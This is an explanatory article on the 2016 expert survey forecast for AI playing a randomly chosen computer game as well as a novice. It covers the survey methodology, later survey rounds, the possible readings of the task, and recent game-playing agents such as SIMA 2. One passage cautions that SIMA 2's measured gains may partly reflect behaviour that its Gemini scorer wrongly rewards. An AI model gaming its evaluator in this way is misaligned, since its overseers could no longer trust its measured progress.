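# The 2016 expert forecast of AI that plays a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice

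## What did the survey ask, and what did the experts answer?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various abilities. The broadest questions are about machines that outdo people at every task, but each edition also lists narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. In one of these tasks, an AI system has to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. In 2016, the experts' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do this within 12.4 years, or by late 2028.

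The AI system only has to match a novice, whereas the best-known contests between people and game-playing machines involve a single game and a champion. The task is hard because the developers do not know which game is coming and the system gets almost no practice. The AI systems of 2016 needed far more practice than people, and two neighbouring items in the survey included figures on this as context for respondents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. DeepMind's deep Q-network, a program that learned old Atari console games from the screen, needed hundreds of hours of play. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how much a system learns from a given amount of experience.

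### The question

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted, or 21%, responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia. They had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 years for those who did not respond.

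Each of the 352 respondents saw four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32 narrow tasks. That averages 44 answers per task, and 44 people answered the question about random games. This is a small group, and not one of specialists in game-playing AI, because tasks were assigned regardless of what respondents worked on.

In the survey item, the system gets less than ten minutes of "game time" to practise a "randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", and then has to match a human novice at it. The system may train on other games beforehand. Without that allowance, it would have to learn from nothing in ten minutes. No person does that, because a human novice at one game has usually seen others and in any case knows what a door or a ladder is for. The wording leaves some details unspecified, such as the pool of games to choose from.

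Respondents estimated when such a system would be "feasible", not when it would exist. The questionnaire, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, defines the term directly above the tasks. A task is feasible once a lab with resources among the best in the field would need "less than a year" to build a system that does it, whether or not any lab would want to. The milestone can therefore be reached without anybody building the system. Even a lab that started work on the day the task became feasible might not finish until almost a year later, so a forecast of late 2028 could still be right if a working system first appeared in the autumn of 2029. The blog post *Atari early* applies the same test to a related survey item, mastery of all Atari games. Its argument is based on what a well-resourced lab could develop within a year and does not require a finished program.

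### The answers

Grace and her co-authors asked every question about dates in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of a task being feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, the other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's description of its method has 25 years as the middle date, but the questionnaire has 20.) AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers under each framing. For the random game and two Atari tasks from the same list, the table shows these medians beside the paper's combined figures.

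| Task | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | Combined forecast: years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random game at novice level, under 10 minutes of play | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25% / 50% / 80% | 12.4 |
| Half of Atari games better than novices, after 20 minutes of play | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40% / 75% / 95% | 6.6 |
| All Atari games better than professional testers | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 60% / 92.5% | 8.8 |

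The top row gives three different dates by which the random-game milestone has an even chance of being reached. The date is mid-2026 based on the fixed-probabilities answers, 10 years after the survey, and 2036 based on the fixed-years answers, 20 years after it. The published figure is 12.4 years, which falls between late September and late November 2028 when counted from the weeks the survey was open.

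The two halves disagreed even more about when success would become very likely. The median respondent given fixed probabilities was 90% confident of success by 2031, while the median respondent given fixed years saw only an 80% chance that any lab would be able to do it by 2066.

The two framings are logically the same question. Someone who thinks the even-odds date is ten years away should put the chance within ten years at 50%, but the median answer was 25%. Grace and colleagues found framing effects in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. In a regression on the question about machines that beat people at every task, the fixed-probabilities framing made a respondent's median date about 29% closer. AI Impacts describes the effect as consistent. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, is less sure. He sampled ten of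 the narrow tasks and found that fixed years gave later forecasts for five of them, including the random game, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

Nobody has shown which framing gives better forecasts, so Grace and her co-authors used both. They did not simply average 10 and 20, which would have given 15.

### From 44 answers to one date

Each respondent supplied three points, each a number of years paired with a probability. Grace and her co-authors drew a smooth curve through each person's points, using the gamma distribution. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers fix it: one sets its shape and the other stretches it in time. They chose the pair that made the squared gaps between the curve and the three points as small as possible. Then they averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that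 the task is feasible within t years, and so on up to the 44th, the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₄₄(t)) / 44

and the published "median" is the value of t at which F(t) reaches 50%. The word can mislead. It does not refer to the middle answer among the 44 people.

The figures below, which are not the survey's own, illustrate why this is near 12. They come from fitting one gamma curve to the three fixed-probabilities medians and another to the three fixed-years medians, as if there had been only two respondents, and averaging the two curves.

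| Years after the survey | Curve through the fixed-probabilities medians | Curve through the fixed-years medians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 27% | 39% |
| 12 | 70% | 31% | 51% |
| 15 | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 48% | 73% |
| 50 | 100% | 82% | 91% |

The average crosses 50% just before year 12, much nearer to 10 than to 20, because the fixed-probabilities curve is steep. Between years 10 and 12, that curve rises 18 points while the fixed-years curve rises about four, so most of the average's increase comes from the confident group. The real calculation used 44 separate curves and gave a slightly later result, 12.4 years.

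Averaging also gives the forecast a long tail that a single date does not show. In the illustration, the middle half of the probability falls between about 8 and 22 years after the survey, or 2024 to 2038, and the average does not reach 90% until well past year 45. By December 2026, ten and a half years after the survey, the averaged probability is roughly 42%. An expert panel with these views would therefore not be surprised whether or not the milestone had been met by now.

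### Why later than Atari?

Only six of the 32 tasks had a later combined date than the random game. Proving publishable theorems, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and writing a bestseller were all more than thirty years away. The other three were beating the best Go players after no more practice games than those players have had (17.6 years), translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document (16.6), and working out the physical laws of a virtual world by experiment (14.8). Several of these tasks resemble the random game because the system has to learn a lot from little information. The forecast for StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game with an enormous number of possible moves, was only 6 years, even though the system had to win at least half of its games against the best human players. Respondents apparently thought it would be easier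 for AI to master a known game than to play a randomly chosen one as well as a novice.

The Atari tasks are the closest comparison. The respondents forecast that AI would take 6.6 years to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The standard of play is much the same as for the random game, and the practice limit is only about twice as generous. But the Atari games are a fixed catalogue for an old console, and the AI can fail at half of them. On the other hand, the Atari task bars knowledge specific to the games, whereas the random-game task allows training on other games. The respondents' dates suggest that they gave more weight to the random-game task's open-ended range than to the help from this training.

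The combined estimate was 12.4 years for the random game and 8.8 years for the harder Atari task, outperforming professional testers on every Atari game. The difference in the medians comes entirely from people who answered in fixed years, who gave all-Atari a 50% chance within ten years and the random game 25%. The fixed-probabilities medians were the same for both tasks, at 5, 10 and 15 years. One task had 38 answers and the other 44, each split between the two framings, which is too few to rank the two tasks firmly on this gap.

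### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts and its collaborators asked new groups of researchers the question twice more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers both rounds. The first had 738 respondents between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and the second had 2,778 between 5 and 24 October 2023. The second was larger because it drew on six publication venues instead of two. Its response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

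The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 medians task by task. For the random game, he gives 2026 from the first survey and 2032 from the second. Each is ten years after its survey, which makes the forecast hard to read as a date. His 2026 differs from the paper's late 2028 because it is the fixed-probabilities median.

In 2023 the forecast may have moved closer, but it is unclear by how much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, lists the six tasks that the combined forecast put more than ten years away. The random game is not among them, so its even-odds date in that survey was October 2033 at the latest. The charts in both versions plot the point but don't label its year.

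A statistical test compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, using only the fixed-probabilities answers. It compared trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends, a sensible step when a few people answer "never". The trimmed mean for the random game was 2.4 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 years later to 6.3 years earlier, and p = 0.21, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The same test on the question about machines that outdo people at every task found a shift of 12.5 years, which was far too large to be chance. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks common to both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

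### Do the experts name a date or a distance?

Alexander starts his explanation for the slide with an observation he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to fall about thirty years after they are made. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting and late enough that nobody asks which current line of research will get there. Alexander suspects that the survey's shorter forecasts work similarly. Most respondents have never thought about the exact task and have no model for calculating a date, so they pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for something hard but not impossible. That number sounds equally reasonable in 2016 and in 2022, so the later survey produces a later date.

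If he is right, the accuracy of any single forecast is partly luck. Suppose people always answer "six years" and the event happens in 2023. The group asked in 2016 will be off by one year, and the group asked in 2022 will be off by five. By that logic, a lab meeting the random-game milestone in late 2028 would not prove much about the foresight of the 44 people surveyed.

Alexander has some good evidence. The 2022 respondents gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2027, but the judges whose rulings Alexander uses had counted that as achieved in 2019. The respondents also predicted that five tasks were four to ten years away, which the same judges ruled ChatGPT accomplished about three months after the survey closed.

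In the 2016 survey, fifteen of the 32 tasks have a fixed-probabilities median of exactly ten years. Seven of those fifteen have the same three answers as the random game (5, 10 and 15 years), including assembling any Lego set, reading a text aloud so well that an expert listener takes it for a voice actor, and explaining a game-playing machine's moves to a layman. The experts probably favored round numbers, since separate thought about robot hands, speech synthesis and unfamiliar video games is unlikely to have produced the same three answers. If most people choose between 5, 10 and 20, opinion can also shift by a year or two without changing the median.

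Not every forecast followed this pattern. Alexander calculated how far each forecast date moved between the two surveys. No change means the experts kept the same calendar date, and a move to six years later means they still expected the task to be the same number of years away. The median task's date moved three years later, and the random game's date moved six years later. Some dates moved much earlier instead, including the theorem-proving date by 29 years and the Putnam date by 24.

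In 2016 the fixed-probabilities median was ten years for both the all-Atari task and the random game. By 2022 the all-Atari median had dropped to five years, while the random-game median was still ten. This suggests that the 2022 respondents, as a group, thought that mastering a known set of games had come closer but quickly learning an unknown one had not. The samples were small, though, with perhaps two dozen fixed-probabilities answers per task in 2016 and about twice as many in 2022. They also came from almost entirely different people, since only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016.

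## What would count as meeting the milestone?

The 44 people who estimated in 2016 when AI would achieve this task may have pictured different tests. Almost every phrase in the survey item can be read strictly or loosely, so a system could pass on a loose reading and fail badly on a strict one.

| Phrase | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "randomly selected computer game" | Any game on the market, with success on nearly every draw | A game from a research collection, with success on more than half of the draws |
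| "including difficult ones" | Hard games stay in the draw and count as much as easy ones | A few hard games among many simple ones |
| "about as well as a human novice" | A newcomer who has also practised for ten minutes | A newcomer's very first attempt |
| "less than 10 minutes of game time" | A running clock and one copy of the game | Unlimited pauses for thought, perhaps with many copies at once |
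| "may train on other games" | No guides or videos about the chosen game | Anything short of playing the chosen game |
| "feasible" | A lab has done it in public | A leading lab could do it within a year |

The strict reading of "feasible" asks for more than the survey did, but graders have used it.

### Which games?

The 2023 survey kept the words "randomly selected", but Grace and colleagues' paper on it labels the item "any new computer game". The words "new" and "any" both change the test. "New" suggests a recently released game, whereas the original item implies only that the game is new to the system, so a thirty-year-old game would qualify. "Any" is a bigger change, because a system that matches novices on 60% of games will probably succeed on a single random draw but cannot match them on every game.

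Whether a system meets the milestone depends as much on the pool of games as on the pass rate. A uniform draw from an online store gives an obscure puzzle game the same chance as a best-seller, while a draw weighted by sales would mostly produce famous titles. One precedent is the standard set of Atari test games, whose selection Katja Grace describes in *Atari early*. Researchers started with 381 titles listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the researchers' emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then picked 50 of these at random. Although the filters removed two thirds of the games, Grace saw no reason to think that they left an especially easy set.

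Matching a novice can be easy in a difficult game, because novices play it badly. Many newcomers to a flight simulator do nothing but crash in their first ten minutes. If no newcomer scores a point in a game, a program that never presses a key ties with them. A test therefore needs a measure of progress fine enough to distinguish human play from random button-pressing.

### What newcomers manage in ten minutes

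For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues paid online workers to play one of four Atari games that was new to them. The players knew only that the arrow keys and the spacebar did something. They beat random play within a minute. Within 15 minutes, on three of the four games, they reached the score of DeepMind's professional tester, who had practised each game for two hours. This comparison favours the newcomers because it uses each person's best score so far but the tester's average. Within a few minutes, the newcomers also passed the scores that a double deep Q-network, an improved version of DeepMind's Atari program, had reached after 115 hours of play.

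One of the games was Frostbite, in which the player hops across ice floes and builds an igloo. Without help, 71 players averaged 356 points on their first attempt and roughly 1,000 after about five minutes of play. A newcomer's first attempt is therefore a much lower standard than their play after ten minutes of practice, and the survey item does not specify which one the system has to match. Giving the system and the novice equal practice seems the more natural comparison.

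The choice of newcomer also matters. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which the survey cites in its notes to neighbouring items, gives Frostbite scores for two of its authors. They scored 3,520 and 4,060 after about five minutes of play, and both had passed the professional tester's average of 4,335 by the twentieth minute. These scores come from sessions of up to five minutes, whereas a first attempt can end much sooner, so they are not strictly comparable with the online workers' 356. Still, the scores vary enough that a test should use a group of people rather than one volunteer.

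Newcomers learn quickly partly because games look like things they know. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then redrew it to hide familiar cues while keeping the rules and layout the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

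| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, so that real objects do not stand out | 7.7 minutes |
| All of the visual cues about objects removed | about 20 minutes |

In the last version, people died 40 times on average, against 3.3 times in the original, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. Most people would fail that version if they had only ten minutes. In a simpler pair of games that differed only in their artwork, people took twice as long with the unfamiliar pictures. They finished the familiar version in about 3,000 inputs, while a learning program that started with no prior knowledge needed about four million for either version.

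Tsividis and colleagues seemed to find the opposite when they blurred the birds, fish and other animals in Frostbite. First scores did not fall (417 points against 356, a difference well within chance). But the blurred shapes still stood out as objects, and the water, floes and igloo remained recognisable. In the platform game, too, hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were. Both results suggest that people rely most on very general habits, such as approaching anything that stands out and seeing what it does. The survey allows an AI system to learn such habits from other games.

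*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well people plan in games they have never played. In the study, 302 people played each other at 40 unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe, and each person played a given game once, straight after reading the rules. A model that looks one move ahead, weighing progress towards its own goal against blocking the opponent, predicted their moves better than one that searches about five moves deep. On average, it assigned the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did. It was the best fit in 37 of 41 games, counting tic-tac-toe itself.

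In a simple board game with known rules, a program with very shallow search can come close to novice play. The players of Frostbite and the platform game, however, had no rules to read. For an AI system facing a random computer game, working out what the player is supposed to do is probably a larger part of the task than planning.

### Pausing, copying and reading up

Read literally, the survey's limit on "game time" lets a model stop the game after every frame and compute for an hour. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* similarly separates the experience a program gets inside a game from the time it spends computing, which can be longer. The practice limit would still test how much the system learns from little experience, but people have to play while the game keeps running. DeepMind did not let its professional tester pause, save or reload. In *Human-Level Reinforcement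 Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), which compared people and programs on 90 small games, each game moved on whether or not the person pressed a key.

The lenient reading removes the limit in turn-based games. If the clock stops while the player thinks, a game of chess takes almost no game time, and a system could practise thousands. Running copies in parallel creates a similar loophole, since a thousand copies played for nine minutes each provide 150 hours of experience.

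Whether a system may read walkthroughs is harder to settle. Unlike the two Atari items, the random-game item does not rule out game-specific knowledge, so a literal reader could allow any amount of reading. But the permission to train on other games would be odd if a system could first study everything written about this one. In the Frostbite experiment, people who read the original manual averaged 1,848 points on their first attempt, and people who watched a competent player for 86 seconds averaged 1,144, compared with 356 for those who did neither. Tsividis and colleagues put the benefit at about five minutes of ordinary play, which is half of the survey's allowance. A full walkthrough would presumably help more. A language model may also have read guides to most well-known games before the test begins, even if the test's rules forbid them.

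### Feasible without a demonstration

Grace published *Atari early* in April 2020, just after DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Grace went through the survey's all-Atari item phrase by phrase and asked whether DeepMind "did or could" do what it required, which meant judging whether DeepMind could build a system that did not yet exist.

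Professional testers set the baseline for at least 49 of the games, and she assumed a similar standard for the rest. As far as she could tell, Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge. The requirement to play "all" Atari games was harder to assess, because hundreds exist and Agent57 had played 57. She reasoned that if the 50 of these chosen at random were a fair sample, a method that works on every one of them should work on most other Atari games, and a well-resourced lab could deal with the remainder in a year. She considered whether eight years of research might have produced methods suited to these particular games, but thought the gap was unlikely to take more than a year to close. She concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

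The same reasoning partly applies to the random-game milestone. Success on a fair sample of games would be good evidence about the whole pool, and a year is long enough to fix a slow connection between a model and a game. But a lab working on Atari knows the catalogue, so it can spend the year on the games its system still plays badly. With a random game, the lab has to finish its work before it knows which game will be chosen. If its system fails on a third of the games in a fair sample, the lab needs a better general method, and it is much harder to judge whether it could find one in a year.

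### How graders have ruled

Levermore marked the item false in February 2023, under the label "Win any random computer game". That is a much higher bar than the survey set, since a novice with ten minutes' practice rarely wins. He also counted only achievements that labs had made public, an approach he called conservative. By his count, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and game-playing was one of the areas where it had progressed more slowly than the experts predicted. His "false" does not count against the random-game forecast, because the date by which the experts gave it a 50% chance was still years away.

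Alexander also listed the item as unmet in 2023, under a label close to the original wording, and described such grading as "hard and subjective". The all-Atari task supports his description, since he and Levermore both listed it as unmet almost three years after Grace had judged it probably feasible. Alexander's label for that task had replaced the survey's "professional game testers" with the best human players, and Levermore was looking for a public achievement. Neither verdict on the random game shows whether a lab could have built a suitable system within a year.

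Forecasting sites have since asked similar questions. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* allows no practice and compares the AI with an amateur who has had none either. Its other conditions are lenient. Programmers may spend days connecting the system to each game, the AI may improve ten times more slowly than the person, and success on more than half of the games is enough. Traders at one point put the chance at 47%. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes but concerns a single Atari game that developers know in advance, not a randomly chosen one.

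### A test for the strict reading

A strict test could run as follows. The numbers are choices, and other reasonable ones exist.

1. The developer freezes the system. A referee then lists every single-player game that a large online store releases over the next three months, leaving out only adult titles and games that will not run on the test computer.
2. The referee draws 100 games at random, ignoring popularity and difficulty, and fixes a measure of progress for each before anyone plays.
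3. For each game, 50 adults who sometimes play computer games, but have never played or watched this one, practise for just under ten minutes. They then play for ten more minutes that count, with a bonus for progress.
4. Fifty separate copies of the system do the same, with no shared memory and no internet access. They get the same screen, sound, controls and in-game instructions as the people, and the clock keeps running while they think.
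5. The system passes a game if its median run reaches at least the people's lower quartile. It passes the test if it passes 96 of the 100 games and its median run stands, on average, at the 45th percentile of the human scores or higher.

Using only new releases narrows the pool, but it is the simplest way to ensure that the system has not read a walkthrough. The threshold for each game is the lower quartile, which allows for chance. A system exactly as good as the typical newcomer would score below the human median on about half of the games, but below the lower quartile on fewer than one in a hundred, if its runs varied as much as people's scores do. The 45th-percentile rule stops a system from passing with scores near the bottom of the human range on every game. A system that could match novices on only 90% of the pool would pass the required 96 games about 2% of the time.

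The human part of the test would take roughly 1,700 hours of play, which a large lab could easily fund. The same results would settle the lenient version of the draw, since 59 passes out of 100 are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a system succeeds on more than half of the pool.

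## Can agents trained on many video games play a new one?

In 2016, the standard example of a program that could learn many games was DeepMind's deep Q-network. It took in the last few frames on the screen and estimated how many points would follow each possible joystick move. It usually played the move with the highest estimate, occasionally played a random one, and corrected its estimates as the points came in. DeepMind used this method on 49 Atari games but trained a fresh network for each, so nothing learned in one game carried over to the next. Each network trained on about 38 days of game time, more than 5,000 times the ten minutes in the survey item.

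Researchers first tried to cut the amount of practice. In 2019, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames at 60 frames per second, so the total is about 1 hour 50 minutes of play, close to the two hours that DeepMind's professional tester had practised. Results go on a common scale:

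human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the tester's level is 100%. In 2021, EfficientZero, a program by Weirui Ye and colleagues, reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. It learned a model of each game from its own play and used that model to plan ahead, which let it learn more from each minute of play. The median is more useful because machines far outscore people in a few Atari games, which raises the mean.

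EfficientZero's result is still well short of the random-game milestone. It played each game for two hours, twelve times the ten minutes the survey allows, in which a program would make only 9,000 decisions. It also learned each game from scratch, although the survey allows training on other games, and it relied on a running score, which many computer games don't have.

### Games kept out of training

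*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reusing a learning method and reusing what a network has learned. The program DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks but learns each task separately. To find out whether knowledge carries over, researchers need to train a single network on many games and then test it on a game left out of its training.

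Some held-out tests are much harder than others. A new level usually keeps the controls and rules of the old ones. A new mode of the same game can change the rules, and Atari programs have failed after such small changes. A new game changes more, but an agent may still do well because walking, aiming and picking things up work as they did in the training games.

Luo and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers trained game-playing models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. More variety helped in worlds related to the training games but gave limited gains in distant ones. The models' skill with the interface carried over widely, but their knowledge of particular worlds did not. An agent could therefore appear to generalise well when tested on a new game that resembles its training games, but still do badly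 on a randomly chosen one.

### SIMA

DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) was an early attempt to train one agent across several commercial games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The agent receives the screen image and a written instruction, such as "go to your ship". Image and video networks, already trained on other data, process the image. Another network combines the result with the instruction and a memory of earlier frames, and the agent then outputs its next eight keyboard and mouse actions. The game keeps running while the agent computes.

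SIMA learned by imitating people. Some players recorded their play and described it afterwards, while others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other playing. The main agent trained on five commercial games (Goat Simulator 3, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Teardown and Valheim) and several worlds built for research. DeepMind mostly used instructions that a player can carry out in about ten seconds.

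An agent trained this way can ignore the instruction and do whatever people usually do in a similar scene. DeepMind countered this by computing the agent's preferences among actions twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerating the difference:

guided preference = π(image, instruction) + λ × [π(image, instruction) − π(image)]

Here π stands for the agent's preferences and λ sets the strength of the push. With λ at zero, the agent did noticeably worse.

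DeepMind's held-out experiment used seven environments, four of them commercial games. For each environment, DeepMind trained an agent on all the others, tested it on the one left out, and compared it with a specialist trained only on that one. The held-out agents almost always beat an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. They could follow general instructions like "go down the hill" and pick up objects by colour. It helped that most games use the left mouse button for grabbing. The specialists were better at actions specific to their game.

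Matching a specialist is a weak test, since the main SIMA agent, which trained on all the games, outscored the specialists by 67% on average. Some of the held-out games were also not completely new, because the image and video networks had already trained on pictures from them. Those networks had not trained on Goat Simulator 3, and the held-out agent did about as well as the specialist there, but DeepMind had relatively little data to train that specialist on.

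Abi Raad and colleagues also compared SIMA with people on a set of tasks in No Man's Sky. The people succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 34%, and an agent without instructions 11%. The judges were strict, and some people failed because they opened the wrong menu before following the instruction. But the people already knew No Man's Sky, and SIMA had trained on it, so the comparison does not measure how either would do in a new game.

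### SIMA 2

In November 2025, DeepMind rebuilt the agent around Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a small, fast version of Gemini that DeepMind trained further on a mixture of gameplay and ordinary Gemini data. The model writes its actions as text, which software turns into key presses and mouse movements. It can reason in words before it acts. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. After learning to imitate gameplay, the agent practised in its training games on tasks with automatic checks for success.

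In those training games, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people had played the games before. Without the gameplay training, the small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of automatically scored tasks from the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

The team held out two games for testing. ASKA is a Viking survival game from 2024, and MineDojo is a set of Minecraft tasks, of which the team used 50. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while the first SIMA completed two. SIMA 2 tried each task from 15 starting points, and a single success was presumably enough to count, so this does not mean that 52% of its attempts succeeded.

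The SIMA Team then recruited people who had played video games but never ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial performance was "approaching" that of a person new to the game, but warned against relying much on a direct comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored poorly.

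The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. The percentages match 8 successes in 25 for ASKA and 3 in 16 for Minecraft. If they come from one attempt per task, the true rates could be anywhere from about 17% to 52% in ASKA and 7% to 43% in Minecraft.

DeepMind also tried SIMA 2 in environments less like its training games. In The Gunk, a story-driven game about clearing sludge from a planet, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with instructions from a person. It worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use an unfamiliar suction tool. In photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that creates explorable scenes from a description, it could navigate to places and objects named in its instructions. These demonstrations did not include success rates or comparisons with humans.

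### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. DeepMind then trains the next version of the agent on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

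The original agent succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with at least several hours of experience. But the same Gemini scores guided the training and measured the improvement, so some of the rise could come from behaviour that the scoring model wrongly rewards.

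A second experiment is more convincing because its result is visible in the game. The agent practised tasks that Gemini proposed. It then built a shelter in ASKA within an hour, with a person giving it instructions, and got much further than it had before. In Genie 3, the agent practised in urban scenes and improved on most tasks when tested in natural ones.

The agent does learn in an unfamiliar game this way, but between rounds of training rather than during one short session. Within a session, SIMA 2 has only a short memory, a limit the team accepted so that the agent could react quickly. People improve much faster. The SIMA Team measured only first attempts because a human player learns the game's workings and layout "within 2 or 3 tasks" and is then no longer a beginner. If the survey's novice also gets ten minutes to practise, then 32% and 19% are too low a standard.

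### How close is this to the survey's task?

SIMA's tests are easier than the survey item in most ways but harder in two. The agent gets no practice in the held-out game before the first test, and the game doesn't pause while the agent chooses its actions.

The biggest difference is that someone tells SIMA what to do. When told to "gather the berries", the agent has to find and pick them, but it doesn't have to work out that the player will starve without food. A novice playing a randomly chosen game has to find a goal, choose what to do next and keep going for minutes at a time. The SIMA Team lists long tasks with many steps among the agent's remaining weaknesses. An agent could complete many ten-second instructions and still make little progress in a whole game.

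DeepMind also chose the games. Abi Raad and colleagues limited the project to three-dimensional games seen through the character's eyes or from over the shoulder, and ASKA and Minecraft involve gathering, crafting, building and fighting, as the training games do. A random draw would also produce card games, puzzles and two-dimensional platform games. *PlaySuite* (2026) tests models on a much wider pool of thousands of games from the independent games site itch.io and the programming contest PyWeek. The highest-scoring model on the itch.io games, Gemma-4-26B, averaged 1.02 on a scale from 0 for no progress to 4 for completing the game. It is a small general-purpose model, so better models may do better, but its score gives some idea of how hard an unselected pool is.

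### Training on hundreds of games

Google DeepMind does not appear to have released a successor to SIMA 2. In early November 2026, its home page still linked to SIMA 2 as its game-playing agent. A week earlier, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) had introduced a new version of the world generator, which could give later agents more varied places to practise. Other groups have trained agents on far more games.

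Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a model on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. Videos don't usually show which buttons the player pressed, so the researchers chose ones with a small on-screen picture of the controller that lights up with each press, and trained a network to read it. NitroGen learned to predict the next 16 actions from a single frame, with no written instruction.

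To test transfer, NitroGen's developers held out one game at a time, then trained the model further on recordings from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. Across two games, the earlier training raised the rate of completed tasks by about 10% on average, and by up to 52% on one type of task when there were 30 hours of recordings. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement could mean going from 50% to 55%. The 30 hours is also 180 times the survey's 10-minute allowance. The results show that training on other games helps an agent learn a new one, but not that it can learn one in minutes.

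*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test on new games. One AI agent turned 568 browser games into test environments by finding the variables that record the player's progress and writing tasks around them. Two other AI players, one that wrote programs to play each game and one that played from screenshots, then attempted the tasks and reported faults. Jiang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 307 hours of the resulting play, giving extra weight to actions that came just before progress.

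The model was not trained on 50 of the games. Training on the others raised its average progress through the tasks in these 50 from 14.3% to 31.2%. On GameWorld, a separate benchmark of 34 browser games, its average progress rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. This is good evidence of transfer, because the model had no practice in the test games and there were 84 of them, compared with two for SIMA 2. But the model could already achieve roughly half of its final score before this training, and the scores include partial progress. The model also received a goal and a guide to the controls, and the game paused while it chose its next action.

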